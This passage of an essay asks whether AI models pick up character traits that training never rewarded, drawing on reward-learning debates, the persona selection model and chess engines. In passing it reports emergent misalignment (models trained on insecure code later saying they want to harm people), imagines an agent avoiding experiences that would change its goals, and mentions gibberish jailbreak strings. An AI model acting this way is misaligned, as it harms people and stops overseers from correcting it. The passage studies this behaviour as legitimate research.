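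Running right is far too narrow to be a character trait, and these are small agents in toy worlds. But they show that a tendency can matter after training even if it made almost no difference to reward during training. Unlike AlphaZero, which plays the same game after training as during it, a language model encounters users and tasks that its training never included.

### What an agent ends up pursuing

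The CoinRun agent received reward for collecting coins but learned to pursue neither coins nor reward. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that people should expect such results, because reward shapes an agent without necessarily becoming its goal. He imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the success, such as recognising and grasping rubbish. It strengthens a desire for button presses only if the robot was already acting on one.

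Turner limits the claim to methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly, but many readers still thought he had overstated it. In the comments, Paul Christiano objected that an agent that chooses whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to outperform one that pursues the task, so training should favour it over time. Steve Byrnes pointed out that no real agent explores everything it could do. Christiano answered that incomplete exploration would make an agent pursue the task instead of reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. Byrnes replied that even if they matched only in the first few examples, an agent could come to care about the task then and, once it was clever enough, avoid experiences that would change its mind. Richard Ngo agreed with much of the essay, but thought that fewer researchers had made the mistake than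 Turner supposed.

*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports a further objection from the writer Gwern, that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The algorithm does matter. AlphaZero's search compares moves by their estimated results, so the complete program comes much closer to pursuing its reward than the CoinRun agent does. Turner's thesis therefore fits language models better than it fits the chess programs, where the argument about traits begins. Applying it to language models still requires care, because they are trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins. Turner said at the time that he had not yet analysed what difference pretraining makes.

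The mouse experiments are compatible with both Turner's and Christiano's views. Training corrected the mistaken goal when it lost the agent enough reward, but not when it almost never lost any. Turner and Christiano disagree mainly about how often reward and task diverge in realistic training. The argument about traits needs only the weaker claim that when two goals earned the same reward throughout training, knowing the reward isn't enough to tell which one the agent learned. Christiano's objection doesn't refute that claim.

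### Characters learned from human text

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* applies this idea to advanced AI. An AI that seeks reward, one with a patchwork of habits and one with an almost arbitrary long-term goal could all do well in training, which supports the claim that many solutions earn the same reward. But one reader objected in a comment that counting possible motivations proves nothing without explaining which ones the network is inclined to learn. CoinRun illustrates the point, since the agents could have learned either of two goals but kept learning the same one.

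For language models, much of that inclination comes from human writing. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a model learns to portray many kinds of people in pretraining, because predicting a text requires predicting what its author or characters would do. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. A network that learned chess from scratch had no such characters for training to refine. If this account is right, game-playing agents are a poor guide to where a language model's traits come from.

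In one version of the account, training examples are evidence about which character the Assistant is. Each answer raises the probability of the characters most likely to have given it. Suppose a model starts with a 98% probability that the Assistant is a careful programmer, who writes insecure code 1% of the time, and a 2% probability that it is a malicious one, who does so 50% of the time. After one training example with insecure code, the odds of malicious to careful are 0.02 × 0.50 to 0.98 × 0.01, or about even. After two, the probability that the Assistant is malicious is about 98%.

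This fits a surprising result called emergent misalignment. Models trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests later said, in unrelated conversations, that they wanted to harm people. This did not happen when researchers changed the requests to ask for insecure code. In the example, if both programmers would comply with such a request 90% of the time, the odds stay at 98 to 2.

Marks and colleagues think this version is probably too strong, but it shows how characters resemble equally rewarded styles. If two characters would give the same answers in training, their relative odds stay the same as after pretraining. Two equally rewarded styles likewise keep their starting ratio of probabilities under a KL penalty. Human text determines which characters are available and how likely each one is, but reward may still not determine which of several the model adopts.

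The account also helps close the gap in the argument. A preference for the Berlin Defence in chess is linked to few other traits, whereas character traits in human writing tend to occur together. Someone who sabotages code, for example, is more likely than average to be malicious in other ways. Training that selects a character for one trait can therefore bring in others that nobody rewarded.

### Evidence for and against the persona account

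Some of the best evidence comes from studies of the networks' internal activity. Wang and colleagues (2025), as described by Marks and colleagues, found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that they could adjust to strengthen or weaken emergent misalignment. The same pattern was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Lu and colleagues found a direction in several models' activity that corresponds to being a helpful assistant, and it existed before the models were trained to be assistants. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes similar patterns that control traits, though it calls the source of those traits "poorly understood". Marks and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may simply find it easier to recognise patterns left over from pretraining than new ones.

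Models also pick up habits that make sense only for people. A Claude model that ran a vending machine told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning got worse when it did, so a reward for playing well would be unlikely to encourage the panic.

Other observations fit this account less well. Certain strings of near-gibberish make models comply with harmful requests, although no human character would find them persuasive. Marks and colleagues compare this to getting a novelist drunk, in that the model is still portraying the Assistant but doing it badly. They may be right, but an account that can explain any inhuman behaviour as a bad portrayal is hard to refute.

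In a sharper test of their own, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which the user, not the Assistant, was about to toss a coin. Heads meant the Assistant would solve a probability problem, and tails meant it would plan to poison a city's water supply. The model predicted heads with 88% probability and tails with 1%. The preference appeared across 50 variants of the text, whereas the pretrained model usually gave each side about 50%.

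If later training had changed only how the model portrays the Assistant, the user's coin should have stayed fair, so the training also affected something beyond the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle how complete their account is. They also expect that much more reinforcement learning could produce goals that belong to no character. For instance, a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch between characters until one held the user's attention, even if none of them cared about engagement. They had not noticed the account predicting less well during 2025, when this kind of training grew considerably, but that is only an impression.

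### Characters that developers write

A simpler objection is that AI companies now design their models' characters. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. The company's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, says the document mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Marks and colleagues see the constitution partly as an attempt to create a new kind of character for the model to draw on, since fiction has many machines like HAL 9000 but few that are comfortable with being switched off.

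If Claude is candid because Anthropic trained it to be, then people set its candour on purpose, as they do a chess engine's contempt. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for the public, accepts that there is "some truth" in this explanation of why its assistants seem human. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Claude also expresses distress and joy, and Marks and colleagues know of nothing in its later training that directly encourages it to express either.

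They also cite a 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues that bears on the conclusion and does not involve games. Adding descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better. Pretraining does not reward good or bad conduct. If the later training was the same, the difference came from the pretraining text.

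This supports the conclusion that traits can arise without anyone rewarding them, but by a route that is not part of the original argument. Whether a trait was rewarded is also a separate question from whether it was intended. Tice and colleagues intended the traits they produced, since they chose the text, but did not reward them. The goblins were unintended, even though a reward had favoured them.

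### Narrow habits and reasons

A preference for the Berlin Defence concerns one position in one game. It is at best a local trait, narrower than anything Doris had in mind, and consistency does not make it broad. A defender of the argument can accept this, because the third premise covers only tendencies that are broad enough. The defender then has to take examples from language models, where narrow training sometimes has broad effects, as in emergent misalignment.

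The objection about reasons is more fundamental. Rachana Kamtekar, one of Doris's critics, holds that a virtue is a disposition to respond appropriately to one's situation and requires practical wisdom. She adds that a person's behavior may look inconsistent to an outsider but make sense given that person's own values and plans. If reward gives an agent no reason to prefer one option, its preference looks like arbitrary picking rather than character.

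But options that earn the same reward can still differ in relevant ways, and a language model can respond to those differences. AlphaZero's search, by contrast, has no other substantive basis for choosing between two moves when its value estimates for them are equal. Suppose two correct solutions earn the same reward, but one also warns the reader that a step depends on an assumption. A model that always includes the warning is following a habit, but one that includes it when the assumption is doubtful and omits it when the assumption is plainly true is responding to something relevant.

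Researchers can test this by changing the relevant facts while keeping the wording as similar as possible. Even a model that passed might only be imitating how thoughtful people use warnings. That worry is fair, although children also start by copying others when they learn when to apologise.

### Four cases

The preference for the Berlin is too narrow to count as a character trait, and it isn't very stable either, since a longer search can overturn it. Practice might give the program a reason to prefer the Berlin, but that would make the Berlin a sensible choice of opening without making the preference a trait.

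AlphaZero's preference for active pieces resembles a character trait much more closely. It appears across many openings and kinds of position, and it varies with the details of each one. The program also became better during training at identifying which attacks would work. Within chess, the preference is therefore broad, steady and responsive to something like reasons. But reward explains most of it, and its only function is to win games. If a surgeon operates readily because her operations succeed, she shows skill and good judgement, and there is no need to call her bold as well. So although this preference is the most trait-like of the chess cases, it provides the weakest support for traits that arise without reward.

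Contempt also affects play across openings, and it lasts as long as the setting stays in place. But the program cannot revise it when it meets a stronger opponent, and a user can remove it between games. The reasons for using it were human ones, such as Vizvezdenec's wish for more interesting middlegames, and Stockfish did not need any desires of its own.

Verbal habits are harder to classify. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its private reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised and reversed its answer. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards "No" on simple arithmetic questions. A habit that overrides a conclusion the model has just reached is hardly responsive to reasons.

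The goblins are a better candidate for a trait, because they turned up in conversations on all sorts of subjects. But mentioning goblins is still only one kind of act, and a whimsical person also chooses odd names, plans silly parties, and knows not to joke at a funeral. OpenAI's instruction to Codex not to mention goblins offers a way to test whether they were a sign of a trait or a verbal tic. A trait would make the model playful in other ways while leaving it serious when the occasion calls for it, whereas a tic would disappear without a replacement.
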